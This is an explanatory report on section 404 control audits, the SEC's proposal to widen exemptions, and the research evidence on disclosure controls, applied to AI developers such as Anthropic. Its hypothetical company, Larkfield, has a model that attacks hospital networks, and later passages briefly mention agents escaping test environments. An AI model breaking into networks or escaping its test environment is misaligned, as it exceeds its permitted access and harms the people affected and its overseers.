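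The auditor starts with the accounts and works down to the procedures behind them. Revenue is a significant item, so the auditor asks what could go wrong with it. Here, a salesperson could record the contract as a single completed sale. The billing system would then count all $240 million at once and overstate the quarter's revenue by $220 million, or 11%. To find such weak points, auditors often follow one transaction from the signed contract to the final accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking staff questions at each step.

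Larkfield has a control for this error. Before each quarter closes, an accountant outside the sales team compares every contract worth more than $10 million with the billing system's schedule, corrects any difference and signs a record of the check.

The auditor tests the control's design by asking whether it would catch the error if a competent person carried it out exactly as written. The design would fail if the accountant saw only invoices, because even a careful accountant could miss the error if the invoices didn't show the dates of service. Larkfield's accountant sees the contracts, so the design is sound.

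The auditor tests the control's operation by finding out whether people actually do the check. The PCAOB ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough. The auditor picks 25 large contracts, looks for the signed records, and repeats the comparison. Four contracts from December, including the $240 million one, have no record because the accountant was on leave and nobody took over. The billing schedules for all four are correct.

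Larkfield's revenue figure is therefore right, but its control did not operate. Under *AS 2201*, an auditor cannot infer from the absence of errors that a control works, and the severity of a deficiency depends on the errors it could have allowed. A deficiency is a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement in its accounts.

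For that judgment the auditor needs a sense of how large an error has to be to matter. A common starting point is 5% of yearly profit before tax. Larkfield's is $1 billion, so errors above about $50 million are probably material, and the missing check could have let through one of $220 million. The grade now depends on whether anything else would have caught it. Suppose the finance director compares each month's revenue with records of how much customers used the models, and investigates differences above a set amount:

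| Differences the director investigates | Likely grade | Who must hear about it from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Above $5 million | Deficiency | Management, in writing |
| Above $40 million | Significant deficiency | Management and the audit committee, in writing |
| Above $300 million, or none | Material weakness | Management and the audit committee, in writing, and the public through the auditor's opinion |

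If the weakness is material, management must disclose it and cannot call the controls effective, and the auditor must publish an adverse opinion on them. The accounts can still receive a clean opinion, as Larkfield's would, because the auditor confirmed the figures in other ways. Outsiders generally don't learn about less serious weaknesses, and the auditor doesn't have to look for them, so what outsiders learn depends heavily on where accountants draw the line for materiality.

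Fraud by senior management points to a material weakness, even if the fraud is too small to affect the accounts. So does poor oversight of financial reporting by the audit committee, whatever the sums involved. An auditor who finds such poor oversight must report it to the whole board in writing. In a case like *Hughes v. Hu*, which concerned an audit committee that barely met, that letter could serve as a red flag.

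### Model safety and the auditor's opinion

None of this work tests whether Larkfield's models are safe. After the attack on the hospitals, the auditor would check whether Larkfield had properly estimated and recorded what it might owe them, but not whether the next model could break into another network or whether the company had run the tests its safety framework requires. Larkfield could skip all of those tests and still receive a clean opinion on its accounts and controls.

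The internal controls include measures to prevent or detect unauthorised use of the company's assets, but only where the loss could materially affect the accounts. They may not cover theft of a model's weights, because companies generally record research spending as an expense rather than an asset. The weights may therefore barely appear in the accounts, even if the model is worth billions of dollars.

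The section 302 certification covers more, because it applies to the whole periodic report and to the company's disclosure controls. If Larkfield's annual report claimed that the company tests every model before release, both executives would be certifying, to the best of their knowledge, that the claim was true. The certification would not cover the false statement in Larkfield's system card, because a system card is not part of the periodic report. Regulators and companies have tried to extend certification to other subjects, with mixed results.

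### The supports behind the opinion

The Larkfield audit worked because everyone agreed on the right answer. Under US accounting rules, which the private Financial Accounting Standards Board writes, $20 million of the payment belongs in the quarter. Accountants argue about how to apply the rules in harder cases, but they still work from the same rules.

The SEC requires management to assess its controls against a recognised framework, and the auditor must use the same one. Most US companies choose the framework published in 1992 and revised in 2013 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. It divides internal control into five parts: the company's general attitude to control, its assessment of risks, its control procedures, the flow of information, and monitoring. The framework gives an auditor grounds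 to object if nobody at Larkfield has considered how revenue could be misstated, but it would not tell the company to adopt a specific control such as checking contracts above $10 million.

Materiality is partly a matter of judgment. Legally, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it significant, and the SEC's staff have warned companies since 1999 not to rely on a percentage alone. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, for example. Even so, auditors who use 5% as a starting point usually reach similar answers independently.

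States license the individual accountants who apply these standards, and a firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. The company pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be agreeable. The act therefore requires the audit committee, rather than the executives whose work is being examined, to hire and oversee the firm.

The PCAOB then inspects the auditors, visiting firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and other firms with such clients at least once every three years. It reviews their work on selected audits and publishes the faults it finds without naming the clients. Its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm corrects them within a year. A new PCAOB standard on those quality controls, which received final SEC approval in November, takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval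 of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

All of these supports except the PCAOB existed before 2002. Congress could require an opinion on controls because accountants had already spent decades working out what such an opinion would mean.

### Which companies need the auditor's opinion

Every public company must have its accounts audited, but many do not need the additional opinion on controls. The exemption depends mainly on public float, the market value of shares not held by insiders. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which proposes changing these rules, a company currently needs the opinion once its float reaches $700 million, or once its float reaches $75 million and its yearly revenue reaches $100 million. Newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can qualify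 as emerging growth companies, which can avoid the opinion for up to five years unless they become large enough to lose that status.

Just over half of public companies were too small to need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls in 2024, but they made up less than 1% of the market's float. Weak controls are common among them. In 2019, according to Audit Analytics, 38.8% of management assessments reported ineffective controls, compared with 6.3% of auditors' opinions.

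The SEC's proposal of May 19, 2026 would exempt many more companies by requiring the auditor's opinion only for "large accelerated filers." To enter that category, a company would need a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least 60 consecutive months as a reporting company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). The current rules require 12 months of reporting and one annual report. The SEC estimates that 26.7% of public companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

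The SEC's case is mostly about cost. The SEC argues that regulatory burdens are one reason companies stay private, and cites a 2025 government study that found section 404 burdens smaller companies more, relative to their size. It also accepts that auditors sometimes find a material weakness that management missed or rated as less severe.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that the 60-month rule would exempt companies that are neither small nor inexperienced. His largest example is GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with a float of $144 billion. It used to be part of General Electric and already obtains the opinion, but it has been a separate reporting company for less than five years. He calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an opinion, 58% of those that need one today. It is hard to see how the rationale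 for size-based relief, that small companies have few accountants, applies to GE Vernova.

Georgiev also questions whether the SEC has the power to go this far. Congress exempted companies that are not "accelerated filers" from section 404(b). The SEC defines that term, so it can widen the exemption by changing the definition. A court might decide that Congress did not mean to let the agency exempt most of the market in this way.

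The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal as of early December 2026. A separate proposal from May 2026 would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Executives at companies that chose this would certify two periodic reports a year instead of four.

### When Anthropic's controls would first be audited

Anthropic's registration took effect on November 18, 2026, which made it subject to these rules (Anthropic, 2026). On the cover of its stock market filing, the company did not claim emerging growth status, presumably because its revenue is too high. It did mark itself as a "non-accelerated filer", the category exempt from the auditor's opinion, but any company without a reporting history starts in that category.

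If Anthropic's financial year ends on December 31, its annual report for 2026 is due by the end of March 2027. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must sign section 302 and 906 certifications by then, or sooner if a quarterly report comes first. That annual report doesn't need an assessment of controls from management or the auditor, because the SEC gives newly public companies a grace period until their second annual report. Until then, the officers may also leave out the part of the certification about designing controls over the accounts.

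Management's first assessment will therefore describe the controls as of December 31, 2027. Under the present rules, the auditor's first opinion would cover the same date. By then, Anthropic will have been a reporting company for more than 12 months and will have filed an annual report. After its $81 billion offering, its float is far above $700 million. Together, these facts would make it a large accelerated filer, with its report due by February 29, 2028.

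If the SEC adopts its proposal unchanged, the auditor's opinion could come four years later. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), if the new rules took effect during 2027, companies would reassess their status as of December 31, 2026. Anthropic would have been reporting for about six weeks on that date. It would not reach 60 months of reporting until November 2031, so the first required opinion would describe its controls at the end of that year and appear in early 2032. Management would still have to assess the controls every year, and Anthropic could voluntarily pay for an outside opinion.

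SpaceX listed five months before Anthropic, but if its financial year also follows the calendar year, its first required opinion on controls would come in the annual report for the same year as Anthropic's, under both the present rules and the proposal. Alphabet and Meta are large enough, and have been public long enough, to need the opinion under both. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, as it expects to, its first required opinion would come in early 2029 under the present rules and in early 2033 under the proposal.

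## Evidence on whether section 404 improved disclosure

No outsider is likely to see an auditor's opinion on Anthropic's controls before 2028. Larger US companies have needed such opinions since November 2004, and accounting researchers have studied their value for two decades. They have examined whether companies' accounts became more reliable, whether reports on controls give early warning of problems that are not yet public, and whether the auditor's opinion adds anything to management's own assessment. Weak controls seem to be associated with unreliable accounts. But most companies whose accounts later proved wrong had reported that their controls were effective, and researchers still disagree about what the auditor contributes.

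### Whether the accounts became more reliable

Company accounts include accruals, which are income and costs for which no cash has yet changed hands. Many accruals are estimates. If Larkfield has invoiced customers for $100 million and expects them to pay $95 million, the $95 million is an accrual. A year later, anyone with the figures can compare it with the cash that arrived. Accruals that regularly turn out wrong are of low quality, whether the cause was carelessness or manipulation.

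Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting*, studied 705 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2005. These companies generally had poorly estimated accruals that did not turn into cash. The link between weaknesses and poor accruals came from weaknesses that affected the whole company, not from problems with a single account. However, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, point out that the link disappeared for weaknesses disclosed under section 404. One possible reason is that auditors who had to examine every important control also reported some weaknesses that did little harm. The 2007 study is therefore better evidence that controls matter than that section 404 improved them.

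*The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2006) compared companies that reported control deficiencies with companies that reported none. Those with deficiencies had unusually large accruals, some raising profit and some lowering it. Managers who falsify accounts usually want to show higher profits, so this pattern suggests honest mistakes more than fraud.

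The same researchers also followed companies over time and found that accruals improved at companies whose auditors confirmed they had fixed their weaknesses, compared with companies that had not fixed theirs. This is stronger evidence than a single-year comparison because it rules out constant differences between companies. But a company that repairs its controls may also be replacing its finance staff or recovering from a crisis, and either could improve the accounts.

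Better causal evidence comes from a cutoff in the rules. When section 404 took effect, US companies with a public float under $75 million could delay complying. A company with a float of $74 million is probably much like one with $76 million, so if their accounts start to differ, section 404 is a likely cause. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this cutoff and found that section 404 made companies report more conservative earnings, which suggests that managers were inflating them less. Section 404 also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

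The fall in market value is a problem for the law's supporters, because the law was meant to benefit shareholders. But the result applies only to companies near the cutoff in the first years, when they were paying to set up their systems. Conservative earnings also aren't necessarily accurate. For US companies, the cutoff introduced management's report and the auditor's opinion together, so the comparison can't show which one changed the accounts.

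Trends across the whole market are harder to interpret. Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, fell by 18% in 2025, continuing a long decline (Hood, *Financial restatements drop 18%*, 2026). They had peaked in 2006 and again in 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office's review *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Many of the 2021 restatements came from shell companies that had listed to buy a private business.

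The decline in restatements is hard to attribute to section 404 because most large companies became subject to it at about the same time, which leaves no similar group to compare them with. Restatements also reflect only the errors that somebody found, so a decline could result from better accounts or from less effective checking.

### Whether reports on controls give early warning

A report on controls is most useful to an investor if it reveals a weakness before the accounts are found to be wrong. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber examined how often this happened at companies that later restated their accounts and were known to have had control weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported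 a weakness also fell over time.

Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were larger, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report them if they were in poor financial health or had new managers or a new auditor. This isn't encouraging for investors in AI developers, which are large and need a lot of outside capital.

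An important limitation, which Rice and Weber acknowledge, is that the study covers only companies that restated. A company that reported a weakness early and fixed it may never have needed to restate, so the sample leaves out some of the system's successes. Hindsight may also bias the results, because auditors treat a restatement as evidence of weak controls, and some of the weaknesses may have been hard to see until the error was found.

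Later research found nearly the same rate. According to GAO's summary, Radu and Zanella (2023) found that 34% of companies that restated their accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the misstated period or the year before. The other 66% had received favourable opinions, which auditors revised after the problem became public.

Fraud by senior managers is a harder test, because the people who run a company can often override its controls. Donelson and colleagues collected 14,093 yearly opinions on controls, covering financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Auditors reported a material weakness in 1,488 of them. The researchers then used enforcement cases and settled shareholder lawsuits to look for accounting fraud that came to light within the next three years. They found 127 cases, and more than 90% named the chief executive or the chief financial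 officer.

The study matched companies that had a material weakness with companies of similar size, complexity and financial health that had none. Fraud later came to light at 2.49% of the companies with a weakness and 0.92% of the others. Companies that reported a weakness were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to have a fraud revealed, although more than 97% of them had none revealed in the following three years. Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds (28%), so investors had no such warning before the other 91.

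Of the legal complaints in the 36 cases, only three mentioned the weakness. This makes it less likely that the reports helped to expose fraud, for example by attracting lawyers, instead of predicting it. Companies with weaknesses also had more of the unusual accounting patterns that tend to accompany fraud, whether or not anyone had accused them of it. The study still omits frauds that nobody discovered, and a settled lawsuit doesn't prove that fraud took place.

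The warnings were limited. In 27 of the 36 cases, the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported the weakness, but the weakness concerned the part of the accounts where the fraud was taking place in only five of those. The weaknesses that predicted fraud were general ones, such as too few qualified accounting staff. In 18 of the 35 cases that the researchers could match with a similar company, the company with the fraud had again received a clean opinion on its controls before the fraud came to light.

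Evidence on ordinary restatements is mixed. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents accounting firms, found in 2024 that companies with material restatements were more likely to have ineffective controls, but that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements. Earlier work by Feng and Li, which Donelson and colleagues cite, found that companies with reported weaknesses restated at more than twice the rate of others. Timing is a recurrent problem in this research because companies often report a weakness soon after announcing a restatement. A study that counts such reports as predictions will greatly overstate how well reported weaknesses predict restatements. Feng and Li tried to remove these cases, and the link remained.

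### How much a clean report tells an investor

The 32.4% figure allows a rough estimate of how far a report on controls should change an investor's mind. Suppose that 10% of companies misstate their accounts in a given year and that 32.4% of these report a material weakness. Suppose also that 5% of companies with accurate accounts report one. (Those reports need not be mistakes, because a control can fail without causing an error, as Larkfield's contract check did.) Among 10,000 companies, the numbers would be:

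| | Report a material weakness | Report effective controls | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts misstated | 324 | 676 | 1,000 |
| Accounts accurate | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 774 | 9,226 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the accounts are misstated | 42% | 7% | 10% |

Without other information about a company, an investor would put the chance of a misstatement at 10%. A clean report lowers that only to about 7% (676/9,226), because companies with misstated accounts usually issue one too. A reported weakness raises the chance from 10% to about 42% (324/774), so it is useful evidence of a misstatement, even though most companies that report a weakness have accurate accounts.

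The results depend on the assumed rates. An SEC analysis of 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, found that 1.5% to 4% of companies made material restatements each year, depending on the type of company. If 2% of companies misstated their accounts, a clean report would lower the chance of a misstatement to 1.4%, and a reported weakness would raise it to only 12%.

Auditors would have to miss fewer weaknesses to make clean reports more informative. If they caught twice as many in the original example, a company with a clean report would have about a 4% chance of a misstatement. The same calculation would apply to an audit of AI safety controls.

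### The penalty for candour

If two-thirds of these companies break the rules by not reporting a weakness, one might expect regulators and shareholders to punish them when the weakness is revealed. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) looked for such punishment among companies that had restated their accounts. Some had reported their control weaknesses before the restatement, while others admitted them only after announcing it.

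The researchers found that penalties after a restatement were more likely for companies that had previously reported a weakness than for those that had kept quiet about one. Class-action lawsuits, changes of management and changes of auditor were all more likely, and SEC sanctions showed a similar but weaker pattern.

One proposed explanation is that a manager who has reported a weakness can't easily claim later to have been unaware of it. A plaintiff who alleges fraud usually has to show what the managers knew, and a signed report that the controls were failing helps show this. Directors face the same problem under Delaware's duty of oversight.

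Another possible explanation is that companies that reported weaknesses had more serious problems, which attract more lawsuits. Nobody can observe the same company both reporting a weakness and hiding it, so the study can't entirely rule this out. But even if this explanation is right, the study provides no evidence that companies fare worse for hiding a weakness than for reporting it.

Suppose Larkfield's chief financial officer must decide whether the missing contract check is a material weakness, which the public will hear about, or a significant deficiency, which it won't. Reporting a material weakness brings bad publicity and no obvious gain if the accounts are right. If they are wrong and the error comes out, the report becomes evidence that the officer knew of the problem. Keeping quiet therefore looks safer for the officer personally in both cases. The best reason to report is that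 publicity may force the company to fix the check before an error grows, but shareholders get most of that benefit.

The auditor is supposed to correct for this by judging independently. But companies were more likely to change auditors when a restatement followed a reported weakness, so the auditor also has some reason to prefer the milder grade.

PCAOB inspections, by contrast, push auditors to report control problems. The PCAOB disclosed in 2013 that 15% of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective (Schroeder and Shepardson 2016, *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control*). *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox 2017) compared audit firms that received different amounts of criticism over several years. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's control audits, the firm went on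 to issue more adverse opinions, especially to clients whose accounts were misstated.

The market-wide figures fit this result. The share of auditors' opinions that were adverse fell from 15.7% in 2004 to a low in 2010, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. The PCAOB began to pay closer attention to control audits that year, and by 2015 the share had risen to 5.3%. Auditors seem to report more weaknesses when someone is checking their work.

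### Whether the auditor's opinion adds anything

Audit Analytics figures show that managers who report without an auditor disclose ineffective controls several times as often as auditors do at other companies. The companies without an auditor's report are mostly small and probably have worse controls, so the higher rate does not establish that managers are candid enough on their own. To isolate the auditor's effect, researchers have to compare companies that are otherwise alike.

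*Have the Costs of SOX Section 404(b) Changed Over Time?* (McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, 2020), summarised by its authors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, makes the closest comparison. It again uses the $75 million cutoff and covers companies with a float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Since 2007, management at companies on both sides of the cutoff has had to report on controls, so after that date the main difference is the auditor's opinion on those controls.

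Companies that needed the auditor's opinion were slightly less likely to report weaknesses. The researchers found no evidence that the weaknesses reported at audited companies better predicted later restatements, as they should have if auditors were forcing out important problems that managers would have hidden. Neither restatements nor unusual accruals showed that audited companies' accounts were more reliable. This counted against another explanation the researchers considered, that auditors had got clients to fix their worst weaknesses, leaving only minor ones to report.

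*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* also supports management's report. It examined companies worth less than $150 million. After previously exempt companies had to start reporting on their own controls, their likelihood of material misstatements fell more than that of small companies that already had an auditor's opinion. But the newly covered companies probably had more room to improve, because the others had fixed their easy problems years earlier.

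Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, reached the opposite conclusion by estimating what exempt companies were hiding. They put the savings in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 at $388 million in total. According to freewritings.law (2018), a legal blog, they measured how audit fees had grown since 2003 at exempt companies compared with other companies. Against those savings they set two costs of misreported controls:

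- $719 million in weaker operating performance, because companies did not fix weaknesses that they had not admitted.
- $935 million in delayed falls in market value, because share prices stayed too high while the weaknesses were hidden.

These costs shouldn't simply be added together. When a share price falls late, people who bought in the meantime lose money, but those who sold to them gain, so much of the $935 million moved between investors. The $719 million is closer to a true loss, and it is still almost twice the savings. But that figure relies on an estimate of which exempt companies had hidden weaknesses, and it assumes that auditors would have found them and the companies would then have fixed them. McCallen and colleagues needed fewer assumptions, so their result deserves more weight for companies near the cutoff.

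Schroeder and Shepardson offer one reason why the results differ. They looked at quarterly accounts, which get no full audit, so any improvement more likely came from the company's own controls than from an auditor's corrections. Audits of controls were associated with fewer unusual accruals in these accounts, but only through 2006. In 2007 the PCAOB adopted a new standard that required less work from auditors, and auditors then reported fewer material weaknesses. The timing suggests the benefit depended on how thorough the audit was, although companies may also have fixed their most obvious problems in the first two years.

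Restatement rates by type of company give some support to both sides. The SEC's figures, again from GAO, are yearly averages for 2014 to 2016:

| Type of company | Auditor's opinion on controls | Companies making a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | Not required | 2.5% |
| Float from $75 million to $700 million | Required | 2.7% |
| Float of $700 million or more | Required | 1.5% |
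| Emerging growth companies | Not required | 4.0% |

Companies below $75 million and those just above it had almost the same rate, which fits the finding that the auditor made little difference near the cutoff. The largest companies did much better, but they also have bigger finance departments. Emerging growth companies, which are mostly young, did worst. None of these comparisons separates the auditor's effect from the effects of company size or age. An exempt company may also restate less often because no one looks hard enough to find its errors.

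Studies that rely on a size cutoff can't settle whether section 404 improved disclosure at the very largest companies, because almost all of them have had an auditor's opinion for years. A company with a float of $75 million may have a handful of accountants whom the chief executive knows personally, so the effect of an outside auditor there is little guide to the effect at a company with thousands of contracts and billions of dollars in revenue.

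### The 2020 exemption

The SEC added the low-revenue part of the exemption in 2020, mainly for businesses such as biotechnology companies, which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything. One such company told the SEC that it would save about $1 million that year and spend the money on research.

Governance Intelligence reported that four accounting professors, backed by the Council of Institutional Investors, called the SEC's analysis incomplete, partly because it quantified the costs of control audits but not their benefits. Allison Lee, a commissioner who opposed the change, noted in her *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* (2020) that one chart appeared to show investors reacting positively when low-revenue companies disclosed ineffective controls. She thought this odd result needed more scrutiny before the SEC relied on the analysis.

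There is little evidence on what happened after the exemption. It began early in the pandemic, which disrupted small companies' accounts for other reasons. None of the research listed in GAO's 2025 review measures whether accounts got worse at the companies that became exempt. The review cites a 2023 survey of 14 biotechnology executives, who thought the auditor's opinion improved controls and made accounts more reliable. They saw a smaller benefit for detecting fraud and raising capital. Their view is interesting because their companies would have to pay for the opinion, but 14 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

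GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. In 93 of them, management said controls had been ineffective, but only after the error had come to light. Among exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 (59%) among companies that needed the auditor's opinion. In a sample of 100, this gap could easily arise by chance. The sample also includes every kind of exempt company, not just those the 2020 change affected, so it can't show what the change did.

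### What section 404 costs

Nobody knows exactly what an auditor's opinion on controls costs, because auditors examine the controls and the accounts together and usually send one bill. Researchers estimate the cost from how the total bill changes when a company loses its exemption, or by comparing the bills of similar exempt and non-exempt companies.

| Cost | Estimate | Source and sample |
|---|---|---|
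| Rise in audit fees in the year a company first needs the opinion | $219,000, or 13% (median) | GAO, 98 companies, 2019–2023 |
| Audit fees with the opinion, allowing for revenue | 19% higher | GAO, 96 companies, 2019–2023 |
| Audit fees with the opinion, near the $75 million cutoff | 50% higher | McCallen and colleagues, 2004–2015 |
| Overhead costs with the opinion, near the cutoff | 25% higher | McCallen and colleagues, 2004–2015 |
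| Companies' internal compliance costs, revenue above $10 billion | About $1.8 million a year | Survey by the consultancy Protiviti, 2023 |

The $219,000 probably understates the full cost of losing the exemption. Some companies pay their auditor to start testing controls a year early, and median fees rose by $80,000 in the year before the change. They rose by another $47,000 in the year after it. A biotechnology company without the opinion expected its audit fees to rise from $500,000 to $1 million, plus $400,000 in internal costs.

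Supporters of the law had predicted that costs would fall as companies and auditors gained experience. McCallen and colleagues found that costs fell in 2009 and 2010 but were back to about their early level from 2011, soon after the PCAOB began examining control audits more closely. The extra scrutiny that made auditors report more weaknesses also seems to have made their work more expensive.

Companies and the PCAOB still disagree about whether its demands on auditors have grown. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the auditor's hours testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's growing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and they had applied it consistently.

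Besides adding compliance costs, Section 404 may reduce innovation. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* used the $75 million cutoff and found that companies subject to the section produced fewer patents, and that other inventors cited their patents less. The effect was stronger at companies short of money. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but the result is consistent with Iliev's finding that the section made small companies less valuable.

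*SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that accounting firms are lobbying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose under the SEC's 2026 proposal. If that is a yearly figure and Georgiev is right that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the opinion, the fees average roughly $250,000 per company, close to GAO's estimate. The accountants have an obvious interest in keeping the rule, but the figure also shows that the typical company would save little.

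The SEC's proposal would exempt 80.8% of public companies from the auditor's opinion, although they make up only 6.5% of the market's float, according to the National Law Review. The best evidence that the opinion adds little comes from companies with a float of about $75 million. The exemption would cover companies with a float of up to $2 billion, and no one has shown that the opinion adds little at companies that large.

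The evidence gives even less support to the rule that would exempt companies of any size for their first 60 months. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spend less than 0.02% of it on internal compliance, so cost is a poor reason to exempt a newly listed company as large as Anthropic. The SEC's own figures also show that young companies restated their accounts most often.

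## Certification of matters other than accounts

The research on section 404 concerns controls over money, and no federal law requires a similar report on controls over model safety. But when a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify each periodic report, they also certify the company's disclosure controls, which can cover facts that have little to do with accounting. New York's financial regulator and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have gone further by making executives sign statements about cybersecurity and privacy.

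### Accounting controls and disclosure controls

Since 1977 federal law has required public companies to keep internal accounting controls. These must give reasonable assurance that management has approved transactions, that the records can support reliable accounts, and that nobody gets access to company assets without permission.

Sarbanes-Oxley introduced disclosure controls. The SEC's rule, quoted in full in *The SEC Levels Up* (Peirce, 2023), defines them as procedures designed to ensure that a company records and reports on time whatever its SEC filings must contain. The procedures must also bring that information to senior managers early enough for them to decide what to disclose. The definition isn't limited to financial information, and no outside auditor gives an opinion on these controls.

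How much safety information the controls cover therefore depends on what a company has to report. No SEC form requires the results of model tests, but an annual report must describe the main risks to the business, significant lawsuits and known uncertainties that could affect financial results. A listed company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a model's weights would probably count as such an incident, but an attack by the company's model on someone else's network might not, because the rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and information.

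In the Larkfield example, the company released its model in March without a required test. The two executives would have certified a quarterly report in May, including their evaluation of the disclosure controls, and the attack on the hospitals came in June. Suppose the testers had no way to tell the people who wrote the report about the missing test. Whether that gap was a defect in the controls depends on whether Larkfield had to disclose the omission. A possible $1 million fine is tiny beside quarterly revenue of $2 billion, but investors might care more about the company's broken public safety promise. The defect would be much easier to show if the report itself claimed that Larkfield tests every model.

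### The SEC's settled cases

The SEC has brought several cases over information that never reached the people writing a company's disclosures. In 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurer, that its website was exposing customers' documents. The company issued a public statement and filed a report with the SEC. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it on the schedule company policy required, but the executives responsible for the statements didn't know this. First American paid about $488,000 in 2021. An AI developer could easily be in the same position if its executives described an incident to investors without knowing that the safety team had already warned about it.

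The SEC went further with the video game company Activision Blizzard. According to the SEC's announcement, *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023), the company knew its business depended on attracting and keeping skilled staff, but lacked adequate procedures for passing complaints of workplace misconduct to the people who assessed its disclosures. The $35 million also settled a separate charge under a whistleblower rule.

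SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. She pointed out that the order did not allege that Activision's warnings to investors about staffing were false or incomplete, or that misconduct was driving employees away. She also objected to how the SEC read its own rule. The rule's text covers information that a company must disclose, but the order relied on a 2002 SEC release to include information "relevant" to deciding whether disclosure is necessary. Peirce argued that if complaints about misconduct count, changes in office amenities might too, and the SEC would end up telling companies how to manage themselves.

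She is right that the order sets no clear limit, but her narrower reading has a practical problem. Executives can't decide whether a fact needs disclosing until they hear about it, so if the controls cover only facts that a company must disclose, someone below them has to make that decision first. At an AI developer, the broad reading would cover reports of failed tests and escaped agents in general, while the narrow one would cover only those already serious enough to matter to investors.

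In June 2024 the printing company R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million over its slow response to a ransomware attack. This time the SEC alleged failures in accounting controls as well as disclosure controls. Its theory was that the company's computer systems were assets and that the company had let intruders into them. Peirce and another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, dissented again. Donnelley settled, as First American and Activision had, so no judge examined the theory in its case. Within weeks, a judge rejected the theory in another case, as Morrison (2024), in *Cyber*, noted when comparing the two.

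### SEC v. SolarWinds

That ruling came in the SEC's case over the SolarWinds hack, which was separate from the shareholders' failed suit against the directors. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of information security. According to a law-firm summary reposted by Publicnow (2024), the SEC treated the company's source code, software products and information technology as its "most critical assets", and therefore treated poor cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. If the courts had accepted this argument, it would also have covered a model's weights, even though they barely appear in a developer's accounts.

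Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case on July 18, 2024. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024), the case was a federal court's first opportunity to evaluate the theory. He held that the 1977 provision concerns controls that keep financial information accurate and complete, and does not cover cybersecurity controls. His rulings on the other claims, which Jenner & Block list, were more mixed.

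| What the SEC alleged | Ruling in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fraud in a "Security Statement" on the company's website | Survived |
| Fraud in press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed as promotional talk too vague to mislead |
| Misleading warnings about cyber risk in SEC filings | Dismissed, because the company had already warned of the relevant risks in stark terms |
| Misleading reports in December 2020, after the hack came to light | Dismissed |
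| Inadequate accounting controls | Dismissed, because the law does not cover cybersecurity |
| Inadequate disclosure controls | Dismissed, because the alleged errors did not show a defective system |

The two claims about controls failed for different reasons. Judge Engelmayer accepted that disclosure controls can cover cybersecurity. SolarWinds had a procedure for grading incidents by severity and sending serious ones to top managers, and the SEC alleged that staff had graded two incidents too low. Engelmayer reasoned that people can make mistakes without the system being deficient. Auditors apply a stricter test to accounting controls. At Larkfield, four missing checks could amount to a material weakness even though every figure was right. An AI developer whose staff underrated an agent's escape from a test environment could probably defend itself as SolarWinds did, if it had a reasonable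 grading procedure.

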